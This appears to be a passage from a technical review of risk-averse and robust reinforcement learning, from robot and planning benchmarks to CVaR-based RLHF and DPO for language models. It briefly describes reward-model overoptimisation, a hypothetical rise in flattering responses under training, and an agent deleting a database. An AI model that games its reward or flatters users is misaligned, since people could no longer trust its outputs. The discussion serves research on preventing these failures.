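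The third task adds a help action that gives a reward of 0.05 when a signal in the input indicates that help is available, and −11/9 otherwise. With clothing images, the robust policies asked for help far more often than the others when it was available, and never asked when it wasn't, choosing low-numbered actions instead. The agent had therefore learned that the cautious action depends on whether help is available.

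This caution also lowered accuracy on familiar images. With help available and one policy per image, the most cautious policy labelled 84 percent of ordinary test digits correctly and asked for help on 10 percent. The policy that averaged over all its networks labelled 99 percent correctly.

The last task requires planning. A car gets 1 point for each space it moves forward, loses 2 for each space of ditch it drives over, and loses twice its speed if it hits an obstacle. It can drive slightly faster than its range of vision safely allows. In training, obstacles appear only in the ditches beside the road. In the test, they also appear on the road, where the agent has no data on the reward for hitting one. Policies trained on the average of the networks almost always drove at full speed. The more robust policies drove more slowly and hit fewer obstacles, at lower speeds.

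The robust policies slowed down because some networks had generalised the penalty from obstacles in the ditch to obstacles on the road. If the training data had contained no collisions, the networks would have had no penalty to generalise. The experiments also test only uncertainty about rewards, since the agent knows exactly how the car will move. Mohammedalamen and colleagues say that uncertain transitions make the problem much harder, because a sound method may have to consider policies that depend on the agent's whole history.

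### Rewards that the agent can't observe

*Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)* (Mohammedalamen and Bowling, 2025) later tested the method on a simulated plant-watering robot that acts in places where it gets no feedback. The robot gains 1 point for watering a dry plant, and loses 1 for watering a wet plant and 0.2 for watering the floor. In a monitored MDP, rewards always count towards the agent's return, but the agent observes them only some of the time.

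In the simplest version, the robot saw its rewards only in the left half of a room. It trained a network to predict rewards there and used the predictions in the right half, where it watered plants almost as well. A method that keeps a separate estimate for every state can't do this, because it never sees rewards for half of the states. Generalising from familiar states is often useful, and an agent that didn't do it would leave the plants in the right half unwatered.

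The same generalisation caused mistakes when Mohammedalamen and Bowling put cacti in the unmonitored half. The robot lost 1 point each time it watered a cactus, but it never saw this penalty. It watered the cacti about as often as the ordinary plants, although it could tell them apart.

To make the robot more cautious, they trained 500 reward networks and used the k-of-N method. The monitored half of the test room contained plants and cacti, and the other half also contained new kinds of plant. The robot sees each kind as three binary digits, with 110 for ordinary plants and 011 for cacti. The table gives the number of waterings per run with a single reward network, and the robust policies' waterings as a fraction of that number.

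| Plant in the unmonitored half | Single network | Worst 5 of 10 | Worst 1 of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary (110) | 4.13 | 1.17 | 1.16 |
| New (100) | 4.01 | 0.20 | 0.19 |
| New (111) | 0.10 | 0.56 | 0.41 |
| New (010) | 0.01 | 0.27 | 0.25 |

With the single network, the robot watered plants coded 100 nearly as often as ordinary ones. Mohammedalamen and Bowling suggest that this code looked especially promising because it is the exact opposite of the code for a cactus. With the robust policies, the robot watered these plants about a fifth as often, without neglecting the ordinary plants.

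It is unclear how much of this improvement came from focusing on the worst networks. Averaging over many networks may have removed most of the single network's errors by itself, but the results include no policy that averages over all ten sampled networks. Going from the worst five to the worst one also changed little for most plants. In this test, the robot had already seen the penalty for watering a cactus, so the results don't show whether the robust method would have spared the cacti in the earlier test, where the robot had never seen that penalty.

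### One risk measure for chance and ignorance

A Bayesian agent, which gives each candidate model a probability, can apply CVaR in three ways. The table compares them at alpha = 0.1 for the earlier example, in which the good model has probability 0.9. The fast method fails with probability 0.04 under the good model and 0.14 under the bad one.

| Objective | Score with two possible models | Score if the failure probability is known to be 0.05 |
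|---|---|---|
| CVaR, over models, of the mean return | 5.8 | 8.5 |
| CVaR over all runs and models together | −5 | −5 |
| CVaR, over models, of the CVaR within each | −20 | −5 |

The objective in the first row, often called epistemic CVaR, responds only to ignorance, so the agent takes the fast method once it knows the failure probability. The k-of-N method approximates this objective. Its agent resembles a robust one but averages over the worst tenth of its beliefs instead of using the single worst model.

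Rigter and colleagues maximise the score in the second row. Their agent also updates its beliefs during the run and, when planning, accounts for what it might learn. The planner builds a search tree in which the agent chooses actions and an adversary alters the transition probabilities within a shared budget. Because the adversary has infinitely many options, the planner uses a statistical model of the results so far to choose which one to try next.

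In Rigter and colleagues' betting game, a gambler starts with 10 units and can bet up to 10 in each of six rounds. The gambler doesn't know the probability of winning, which averages 10/11 under the prior. In the driving game, a car crosses a city with four types of road, whose travel times have unknown distributions. The researchers drew a new environment from the prior for each of 2,000 runs. In the table, each CVaR planner optimised CVaR at the level given in the column heading.

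| Planner | Betting: CVaR at 0.03 | Betting: mean | Driving: CVaR at 0.2 | Driving: mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVaR with a distribution over models | 9.98 | 10.0 | 27.8 | 38.3 |
| CVaR with the average model | 0 | 15.7 | 20.4 | 36.6 |
| Mean with a distribution over models | 0 | 59.4 | 21.5 | 50.2 |

At alpha = 0.03, the first planner practically stopped betting. The second planner treated betting as safe because it replaced the distribution over models with its average. With a fixed winning probability of 10/11, the gambler loses the first three rounds only once in 1,331 games. Under the prior, some games have much worse odds, so the chance of three initial losses is about 3.5 percent, which is enough to fill the worst 3 percent of games.

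The planner tracks nature's remaining budget as a CVaR level, so it may not find the best policy, as Hau and colleagues showed for methods of this kind. The scores come from simulated runs, so they still fairly compare the policies it found. But all the test environments came from the planner's prior, so the experiments don't test what happens when the prior is wrong.

Hau and colleagues apply the same risk measure at both levels in RASR (risk-averse soft-robust). With CVaR, this is the strict objective in the third row. With entropic risk, the tower property makes the two-level score equal to the score over all runs and models together, so the agent can plan by dynamic programming with the average model. In this example, that score is 6.79 for the fast method at beta = 0.05. Hau and colleagues report that their algorithms for entropic risk and EVaR consistently reduced risk, as measured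 by EVaR and other standard risk measures.

This simplification assumes that a new model is drawn independently at every step. But in a fixed environment, the same model applies at every step, even if the agent doesn't know which one it is. Suppose an agent with beta = 0.01 has to commit to one method for 100 jobs. If the model is redrawn before each job, the fast method is worth about 827 and the agent prefers it to the slow method, which is worth 800. If one unknown model applies to all 100 jobs, the fast method is worth only about 726. Hau and colleagues chose the first assumption because it is easier to optimise, and they describe their results as a foundation for work on the second.

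### Planning from a fixed dataset

Many agents have to learn from past data without trying actions themselves, which is called offline reinforcement learning. The agent's model may wrongly predict excellent results for actions that are missing from the data, and the agent may then choose them. Designers usually prevent this with a separate technique, such as keeping the policy close to the behaviour in the data. *One Risk to Rule Them All* (Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes, 2022) proposed a method called 1R2R, which uses risk aversion for this purpose in addition to its usual one.

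1R2R trains an ensemble of neural networks to predict the next state and the reward. It then simulates short runs from states in the dataset. At each step, it samples several possible next states from the ensemble, keeps the fraction alpha with the lowest estimated values, and continues from one of these, chosen at random. A standard algorithm trains the policy on a mixture of these runs and the real data. The objective is close to iterated CVaR.

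The samples vary for two reasons: the environment is random, and the networks disagree. If both effects follow bell curves with standard deviations σ_A (chance) and σ_E (disagreement), and the value changes by K per unit of state, CVaR lowers the predicted value by

m(alpha) × |K| × √(σ_A² + σ_E²),

where m(alpha) depends only on the level and is about 1.75 at alpha = 0.1. A large value of either kind of uncertainty therefore makes an action less attractive.

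In robot simulations without randomness, 1R2R can help only by making the agent cautious about its model. On one Hopper dataset, 1R2R with CVaR reached a normalised mean score of 92.9, compared with 55.3 when the simulated runs were not biased towards bad outcomes. On several other datasets, training without risk aversion was unstable and the value estimates diverged.

Two further tasks include randomness. In one, the agent exchanges currency at a fluctuating rate before a deadline, and in the other it chooses drug doses for simulated HIV patients. The table compares 1R2R with two reduced versions of itself, the earlier risk-sensitive method CODAC, and RAMBO, a robust method that trains on pessimistic model predictions but otherwise maximises the mean return. CVaR in the table is static, with alpha = 0.1.

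| Method | Currency: CVaR | Currency: mean | HIV: CVaR | HIV: mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1R2R with CVaR | 64.0 | 78.8 | 53.9 | 73.5 |
| 1R2R without risk aversion | 31.4 | 99.7 | 41.2 | 56.7 |
| 1R2R with a single network | 61.3 | 80.1 | 47.3 | 64.3 |
| RAMBO | 28.7 | 99.6 | 52.5 | 73.3 |
| CODAC | 67.6 | 74.0 | 26.7 | 59.9 |

The currency task clearly separates the effects of the two kinds of caution. RAMBO protects against model errors but not against the risk of a bad exchange rate, and it scores almost the same as 1R2R without risk aversion. Replacing 1R2R's ensemble with a single network makes little difference in this task, so most of 1R2R's benefit comes from aversion to chance. In the HIV task, RAMBO does about as well as 1R2R on both measures.

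1R2R did badly on robots with added random forces when the datasets mixed mediocre and expert behaviour. In the hardest of these tests, with the two-legged Walker, its CVaR score was 10.8, while a simple method that stays close to the recorded behaviour scored 60.2. Rigter and colleagues also tuned the length of the simulated runs and the level of risk aversion by testing policies in the real environment, which someone with only a fixed dataset couldn't do.

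### When the agent misses what is new

All of these methods need a signal that a situation is unfamiliar. A common one is disagreement within an ensemble of networks, but networks with the same design and training data can make the same mistake. Löhr and colleagues measured how well such disagreement separates new images from familiar ones. A score of 1 means the networks always disagree more on a new image than on a familiar one, 0.5 is no better than chance, and 0 means they always disagree less.

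Ensembles of networks trained on a standard set of everyday photographs scored above 0.9 on all the new image sets, but four kinds of ensemble trained on images of blood cells scored between 0.02 and 0.05 on breast scans. These four were almost always more certain about the scans than about the blood cells, so an agent relying on them would have been less cautious with the unfamiliar images. Löhr and colleagues' own method, which measures the distance to training examples, scored 0.98, although it too depends on how well its network represents new images.

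Too much disagreement among the networks is also a problem. Mohammedalamen and colleagues repeated the first digit task with slightly noisy rewards and less training data. With 10 percent of the images, robust policies asked for help even more readily than with all of them. With 1 percent, making the policy more robust no longer made it ask for help more often. The networks had been trained on too few examples to consistently predict the same reward for asking for help, so the cautious action looked uncertain too. An agent therefore needs a lot of ordinary experience before it can tell which actions are safe in unfamiliar situations.

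A Bayesian agent depends on its prior in a similar way. After ten clean tries of the fast method, a prior that treats every failure probability as equally likely gives an estimated failure probability of 1/12. The fast method's mean is then 7.5, so even a risk-neutral agent chooses the slow method. The prior from the betting game, with failures in place of lost bets, gives an estimate of 1/121. The mean is then about 9.8, and the agent chooses the slow method at alpha = 0.1 but the fast method at alpha = 0.2. With a prior that rules out failures, the fast method's value is 10 at any alpha. With so few tries, the prior affects the decision at least as much as alpha does.

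A single risk measure can also give little weight to ignorance in a noisy environment. In the formula for 1R2R, with K = 1 and alpha = 0.1, disagreement of 3 units lowers the value of an action by about 5.3 if the environment has no randomness. If randomness contributes a standard deviation of 10, the same disagreement lowers the value by only a further 0.8. The penalty for unfamiliar actions is therefore smallest where outcomes vary most. Rigter and colleagues suggest risk measures with a separate setting for each kind of uncertainty, which might help when the estimate of either one is unreliable.

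## Training experiments with language models

Researchers have also tried both kinds of caution on language models, mostly small ones. A language model writes a response one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. *Risk-Averse Fine-tuning of Large Language Models* (Chaudhary, Dinesha and colleagues, 2025) describes this as an MDP. The state is the text so far, the action is the next token, and the next state is the text with that token added. Each action has only one possible result, so the environment adds no randomness. A reward model, a network trained to predict people's preferences, scores the finished response, and this score is the return.

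### Where the uncertainty is

The standard method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), starts from a reference policy, usually a model that has already learned to imitate good responses. It then maximises

E[r(x,y)] − w × KL(π‖π_ref),

where r(x,y) is the reward model's score for response y to prompt x, π is the policy in training and π_ref is the reference policy. The second term is a penalty for moving away from the reference policy, and w sets its size.

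When a language model only generates text, the randomness in its return comes from outside the transitions. The model samples its tokens, so the same prompt can get a good response one time and a harmful one the next. Prompts also vary in difficulty, reward models make mistakes, and the people whose preferences they predict disagree. A model that uses tools also acts in an environment in the ordinary sense, where its commands can have unexpected results and the return depends on the whole episode.

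| What varies | What nature can change | Can caution change the ideal policy? |
|---|---|---|
| Sampled responses to one prompt | How often each response comes up | No |
| Prompts | How common each kind of prompt is | No |
| Reward models, judges or opponents | Which of them count most | Yes |
| Results of tool use | What an action leads to | Yes |

The last column assumes a model flexible enough to choose its responses to each prompt separately. Suppose 95 percent of prompts are ordinary, with an average score of 10, and 5 percent are hostile, with an average of −20. The CVaR dual defines the CVaR over prompts at alpha = 0.1 as the mean score under the worst mix in which no prompt is more than ten times as common as before. Hostile prompts make up half of that mix, so the CVaR is −5. Optimising CVaR over prompts is therefore distributionally robust optimisation over prompts, as Horwitz,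 Gonzales and colleagues (2026) point out in *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty*. They add that it doesn't change the best response to any prompt, only which prompts the training concentrates on. That focus matters when a model is too small, or its training too short, to do well on all prompts.

### The reference penalty as a form of robustness

The penalty in RLHF already protects against some errors in the reward model. Eysenbach and Levine showed in *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems* (2021) that an agent with an entropy bonus, which rewards it for keeping its actions random, maximises its worst-case return over a set of altered reward functions. The same holds for the KL penalty:

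E_π[r] − w × KL(π‖π_ref) = min over Δ of E_π[r − Δ], where E_ref[exp(Δ/w)] ≤ 1.

Here Δ(y) is the amount by which nature lowers the reward of response y, and E_ref is the average under the reference policy. An entropy bonus is, up to a constant, the case where the reference policy picks every action with equal probability.

The worst-case reduction in reward is Δ = w × log(π/π_ref), so responses that have become more common lose reward. Suppose the reference policy flatters the user in 1 percent of its responses and training raises this to 90 percent. With w = 1, the worst case lowers the reward for flattery by 4.5 and raises the reward for everything else by 2.3. The policy's average reward falls by 3.8, which equals its KL penalty.

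Every reward change in the set leaves the reference policy's average reward at least as high as before, so the guarantee doesn't cover a reward model that overestimates that average. Within the set, the reward for a single response can fall by at most w × log(1/π_ref(y)). This is 0.7w for a response that the reference policy gives half the time and 13.8w for one that it gives once in a million. The penalty therefore allows for larger reward errors on responses that are rarer under the reference policy, even if the reward model was trained on similar responses.

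Brekelmans and colleagues worked out the corresponding sets for other penalties in *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary* (2022). Eysenbach and Levine's result is weaker for changes in transition probabilities, because the agent maximises only a lower bound on a worst-case objective and must train on a transformed reward that includes the logarithm of the original reward.

### CVaR over responses

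Chaudhary and colleagues developed RA-RLHF, the first of the CVaR methods here. They fine-tuned GPT-2 and the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J to continue film reviews positively and offensive comments without toxicity. Training becomes risk-averse gradually, as in Greenberg and colleagues' method. Chaudhary and colleagues report that RA-RLHF scored higher than ordinary RLHF, especially on the most negative prompts.

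A continuation can get a higher sentiment score even when it fits the prompt poorly. In one example, the prompt is a review that calls a film awful and its plot stupid, then breaks off after "The acting". The ordinary RLHF model's continuation scores −1.50. The RA-RLHF model continues "was fantastic and I loved", which scores 0.69 but makes little sense after that opening.

RA-RLHF needs a new model for each alpha. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, trained a single model that takes alpha as an input. A small network turns alpha into weights for five sets of extra parameters, which add about 1 percent to the model's size. For each prompt, the model maximises the CVaR of

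G = r − w × log(π/π_ref),

the reward minus the penalty for that particular response.

With exact training and a flexible enough model, this objective has the same solution at every alpha. Suppose the reference policy gives a helpful response worth 10 with probability 0.95 and a harmful one worth −20 with probability 0.05, and w = 10. Ordinary RLHF lowers the probability of the harmful response to 0.0026. G is then 9.5 for both responses, because the harmful one is now so rare that its penalty term is a large bonus. The CVaR of G is therefore 9.5 at every alpha. No policy can do better, since 9.5 is the highest possible mean of G and CVaR never exceeds the mean. Alpha would affect the solution if the designer applied CVaR to the reward alone and then subtracted the average penalty.

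Alpha affected the results of the experiments. The main tests used Pythia-70M, which has only 70 million parameters. The table gives CVaR at two levels that the adjustable model did not train on. The safety scores come from a model that rates harmfulness, and the sentiment scores from a classifier of film reviews.

| Policy | Safety, alpha = 0.2 | Safety, alpha = 0.8 | Sentiment, alpha = 0.2 | Sentiment, alpha = 0.8 |
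|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | −2.83 | −2.38 | 0.52 | 0.57 |
| RA-RLHF for alpha = 0.1 | 8.48 | 9.14 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| RA-RLHF for alpha = 0.9 | 5.57 | 8.74 | 0.29 | 0.89 |
| RA-RLHF, trained for each level | 8.58 | 9.21 | 0.68 | 0.91 |
| One adjustable model | 8.54 | 9.19 | 0.67 | 0.90 |

The adjustable model performs nearly as well as the separately trained ones. On safety, the policy trained for alpha = 0.1 scores better than the one trained for alpha = 0.9, even when both are evaluated at alpha = 0.8, where CVaR is close to the mean. The cautious objective therefore seems to have improved learning overall. The sentiment results show an apparent trade-off, but those scores varied by about 0.25 between training runs. Any effect of alpha on the adjustable model must come from the limits of a small model and approximate training. The comparison doesn't include an ordinary RLHF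 policy, and the policy trained for alpha = 0.9 is the closest substitute.

### Risk at each token

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) avoids the separate reward model. It trains on pairs of responses, of which people preferred one, y⁺, to the other, y⁻. The policy's margin for a pair is

m = w × [ log(π(y⁺)/π_ref(y⁺)) − log(π(y⁻)/π_ref(y⁻)) ],

and training minimises log(1 + exp(−m)), which falls as the margin grows.

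Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Risk-aware Direct Preference Optimization under Nested Risk Measure*, add a correction for drift from the reference policy at each token. Each token's drift would be a KL divergence if they used an ordinary average, but they use a risk measure such as CVaR instead, so tokens in one tail of the drift count for more. They report a better balance between following preferences and limiting drift on film reviews, helpful and harmless dialogues, and the AlpacaEval benchmark. The method addresses the risk that the model departs from its reference, not the risk that it does harm.

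Some training for reasoning uses a risk-seeking objective instead of a risk-averse one, so it favours the best attempts. *Risk-Sensitive RL for Alleviating Exploration Dilemmas in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that this beat ordinary GRPO at finding at least one correct answer in many tries.

### Risk-sensitive preference games

Caution can change the optimal policy when the risk comes from something that can't be inferred from the prompt. In Nash learning from human feedback, a response's score is the probability that a judge prefers it to an opponent's response, and the model trains by playing against itself. Horwitz and colleagues replace the average over the opponent's responses with CVaR or entropic risk. Suppose one response always beats half of the opponent's responses and always loses to the rest, while another has an even chance against each. Both win half the time, but CVaR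 at alpha = 0.25, which averages over the worst quarter of the opponent's responses, gives the first a score of 0 and the second 0.5.

Horwitz and colleagues proved that one model can be trained for both players, even though the risk measure is nonlinear. One model is enough because adding a constant to every win probability adds the same constant to the risk-adjusted score. Training converges at a geometric rate if the reference penalty is strong enough relative to the distortion the risk measure introduces.

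Gemma-2 2B was fine-tuned on PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset labeled for both helpfulness and harm. A response won only if a judge preferred it and a second model rated it safer. The table gives the average win rate, in percent, on the worst eighth of the prompts in each test set.

| Training objective | Random prompts | Safety and preference conflict | Severe harm | Mild harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 27.1 ± 12.3 | 33.8 ± 9.7 | 57.2 ± 5.7 | 50.8 ± 7.0 |
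| Entropic, beta = 5 | 30.8 ± 8.5 | 37.1 ± 8.6 | 54.8 ± 6.3 | 48.8 ± 6.3 |
| Entropic, beta = 10 | 37.1 ± 9.5 | 40.3 ± 8.9 | 60.9 ± 4.8 | 53.6 ± 7.1 |
| CVaR, alpha = 0.25 | 36.8 ± 9.1 | 37.2 ± 8.9 | 56.5 ± 5.6 | 49.4 ± 8.1 |
| CVaR, alpha = 0.125 | 30.8 ± 9.6 | 34.2 ± 9.0 | 56.8 ± 5.4 | 48.6 ± 8.7 |

The evidence that risk-averse training improves robustness is weaker than suggested by Horwitz and colleagues, who conclude that it does so without significantly reducing average performance. Only the policy with beta = 10 leads on all four sets, and the other three risk-averse policies fall below the risk-neutral one on both harm sets. Every risk-averse result overlaps with the risk-neutral one, and an eighth of 100 prompts is only about a dozen.

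The risk-neutral policy in the table also trained against only one opponent response at a time, whereas a risk measure needs several. When both kinds of policy trained with eight, they performed much the same on random prompts, apart from a gain of 1 to 3 points in safety. The differences were larger on the harder sets.

The study also included two methods that divide the training data by severity of harm, and both did slightly worse than the risk-averse game methods. This is only a partial comparison of risk-sensitive and robust training, because the first method gives the four severity levels fixed weights of 1, 2, 4 and 8 and so doesn't optimize for the worst case. The second applies CVaR across the levels, which puts more weight on whichever levels the model handles badly.

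### Robust preference training

Robust versions of DPO guard against changes in different parts of the data. *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) allows the prompt distribution to shift within a limited total variation distance. *Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) builds uncertainty sets around the whole distribution of preference data, and its Wasserstein version is called WDPO. *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) covers only the preference labels. It argues that developers control how they collect prompts and responses and can reduce that uncertainty with more data, while human judgements stay noisy.

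Jian and Yang (2026), in *TPO*, use three sets at once, for the proportions of different groups in the data, the prompts within each group, and the labels. The label set lets nature reverse each recorded preference with probability up to ρ. A limit on density ratios couldn't do this, since the reverse label has a nominal probability of 0. Reversing a label raises the DPO loss by exactly m, so when the margin is positive the worst-case loss is

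log(1 + exp(−m)) + ρ × m.

In ordinary DPO, a larger margin always lowers the loss. The loss used here is lowest at a margin of log((1 − ρ)/ρ), which is about 2.9 when ρ = 0.05. At that margin, the model assigns a 95 percent probability to the recorded preference being right, the lowest probability the set allows.

To test the method, Jian and Yang built preference pairs from a dataset of emotional texts and sorted them into six groups by similarity. They then changed the group proportions, replaced words in the prompts with synonyms, changed the rule that determines the preferred response, or did all three. The table gives the percentage of pairs that Qwen2.5-0.5B ranked correctly. Dr.DPO is an earlier method for noisy preference data.

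| Method | Worst group, no change | Worst group, new proportions | Worst group, all changes | Average, all changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 77.8 | 76.2 | 76.4 | 82.6 |
| Dr.DPO | 81.4 | 77.1 | 75.2 | 81.3 |
| WDPO | 84.1 | 78.9 | 78.8 | 84.2 |
| TPO, groups only | 77.3 | 76.8 | 76.1 | 82.1 |
| TPO, prompts only | 83.8 | 80.4 | 79.7 | 84.4 |
| TPO, labels only | 78.3 | 78.0 | 76.1 | 83.2 |
| TPO, all three | 85.1 | 81.7 | 79.9 | 85.3 |

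The groups-only version is the worst-group objective that Ramesh and colleagues proposed for preference training in 2024. It barely improves on DPO even when the group proportions change, the case it is designed for. Most of TPO's advantage seems to come from the prompt set, under which the model trains on slightly altered versions of each prompt's internal representation.

As in the robot simulations, better learning in general may explain much of the result, since TPO's lead over DPO in the worst group is larger when nothing changes (7.3 points) than when everything does (3.5 points). The performance of the earlier robust methods also depended on the model. With Llama-3.2-1B, Dr.DPO scored below plain DPO on every measure, and WDPO scored below it on all but one.

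The researchers also reversed some of the training labels. A method designed for random errors did best when the reversals were random, while TPO did best at high error rates when the researchers reversed the clearest preferences. Robust training didn't noticeably harm general ability. With Llama-3.1-8B, the instruction-following score rose from 75.4 to as much as 79.6, and most other scores moved by about a point or less.

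### Ensembles of reward models

A designer can also train several reward models and score each response by the lowest of their ratings. Suppose three models rate a confident answer 9, 9 and 2, and all rate a request for clarification 6. The request then scores higher, 6 to 2, even though the confident answer has the higher average rating.

In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), Coste and colleagues tested scoring each response by the lowest rating from several reward models, with a larger reward model standing in for human judgement. When a policy is trained too hard against one reward model, its score keeps rising while the larger model's rating falls. Using the lowest rating almost eliminated this problem when the policy chose the best of many sampled responses. With reinforcement learning it reduced the problem, and adding a small penalty for moving away from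 the reference model prevented it. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein and colleagues, 2023) found that the lowest rating is still wrong if all the reward models make the same mistake. Ensembles did better when their members were pretrained separately, but the members still shared some errors.

The reward models can also represent different groups of people. In *MaxMin-RLHF* (2024), Chakraborty and colleagues learned a separate reward function for each of several groups and trained the policy to maximise the average reward of the group with the lowest average. These reward models differ because the groups' preferences differ, so collecting more data won't remove the disagreement.

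### What toxicity and preference scores leave untested

The experiments by Chaudhary, Liu, Horwitz, Jian and their colleagues all score written responses. None trains a model to use tools or compares risk-sensitive and robust training in a deployed product. In the hidden-hazard tasks of Dong and colleagues, the agent can check before it acts, which makes these tasks closer to the case of an agent that deletes a database.

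A toxicity score depends only on the text, while the harm a command does depends on facts outside the text, such as whether a backup exists, so the same command can be harmless in one episode and disastrous in the next. A developer can also sample several text responses and discard the bad ones, but can't do this with actions that take effect immediately.

The tests are also too small to detect rare failures reliably. Horwitz and colleagues sampled four responses to each of 100 random prompts. If a policy failed once in a thousand responses, about two times in three a sample of 400 would contain no failures. Training has the same problem. CVaR can't give weight to a destructive command that never came up, just as it didn't account for unrecorded crashes in the driving task of Löhr and colleagues.

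Preference scores may even penalise caution. Bao, Huang and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* that a model which asks for missing authorisation can be rated less helpful than one that just answers. They gave four models 91 prompts with conflicting aims, disagreement between the people affected, or missing information. By their criteria, only 13.7 percent of the responses handled the difficulty properly, or 27.2 percent including partial successes. Some of the failures looked careful but didn't address whether the user had permission. If a reward model scores an immediate answer higher than a necessary clarifying question, applying CVaR to those scores won't teach the agent to ask.
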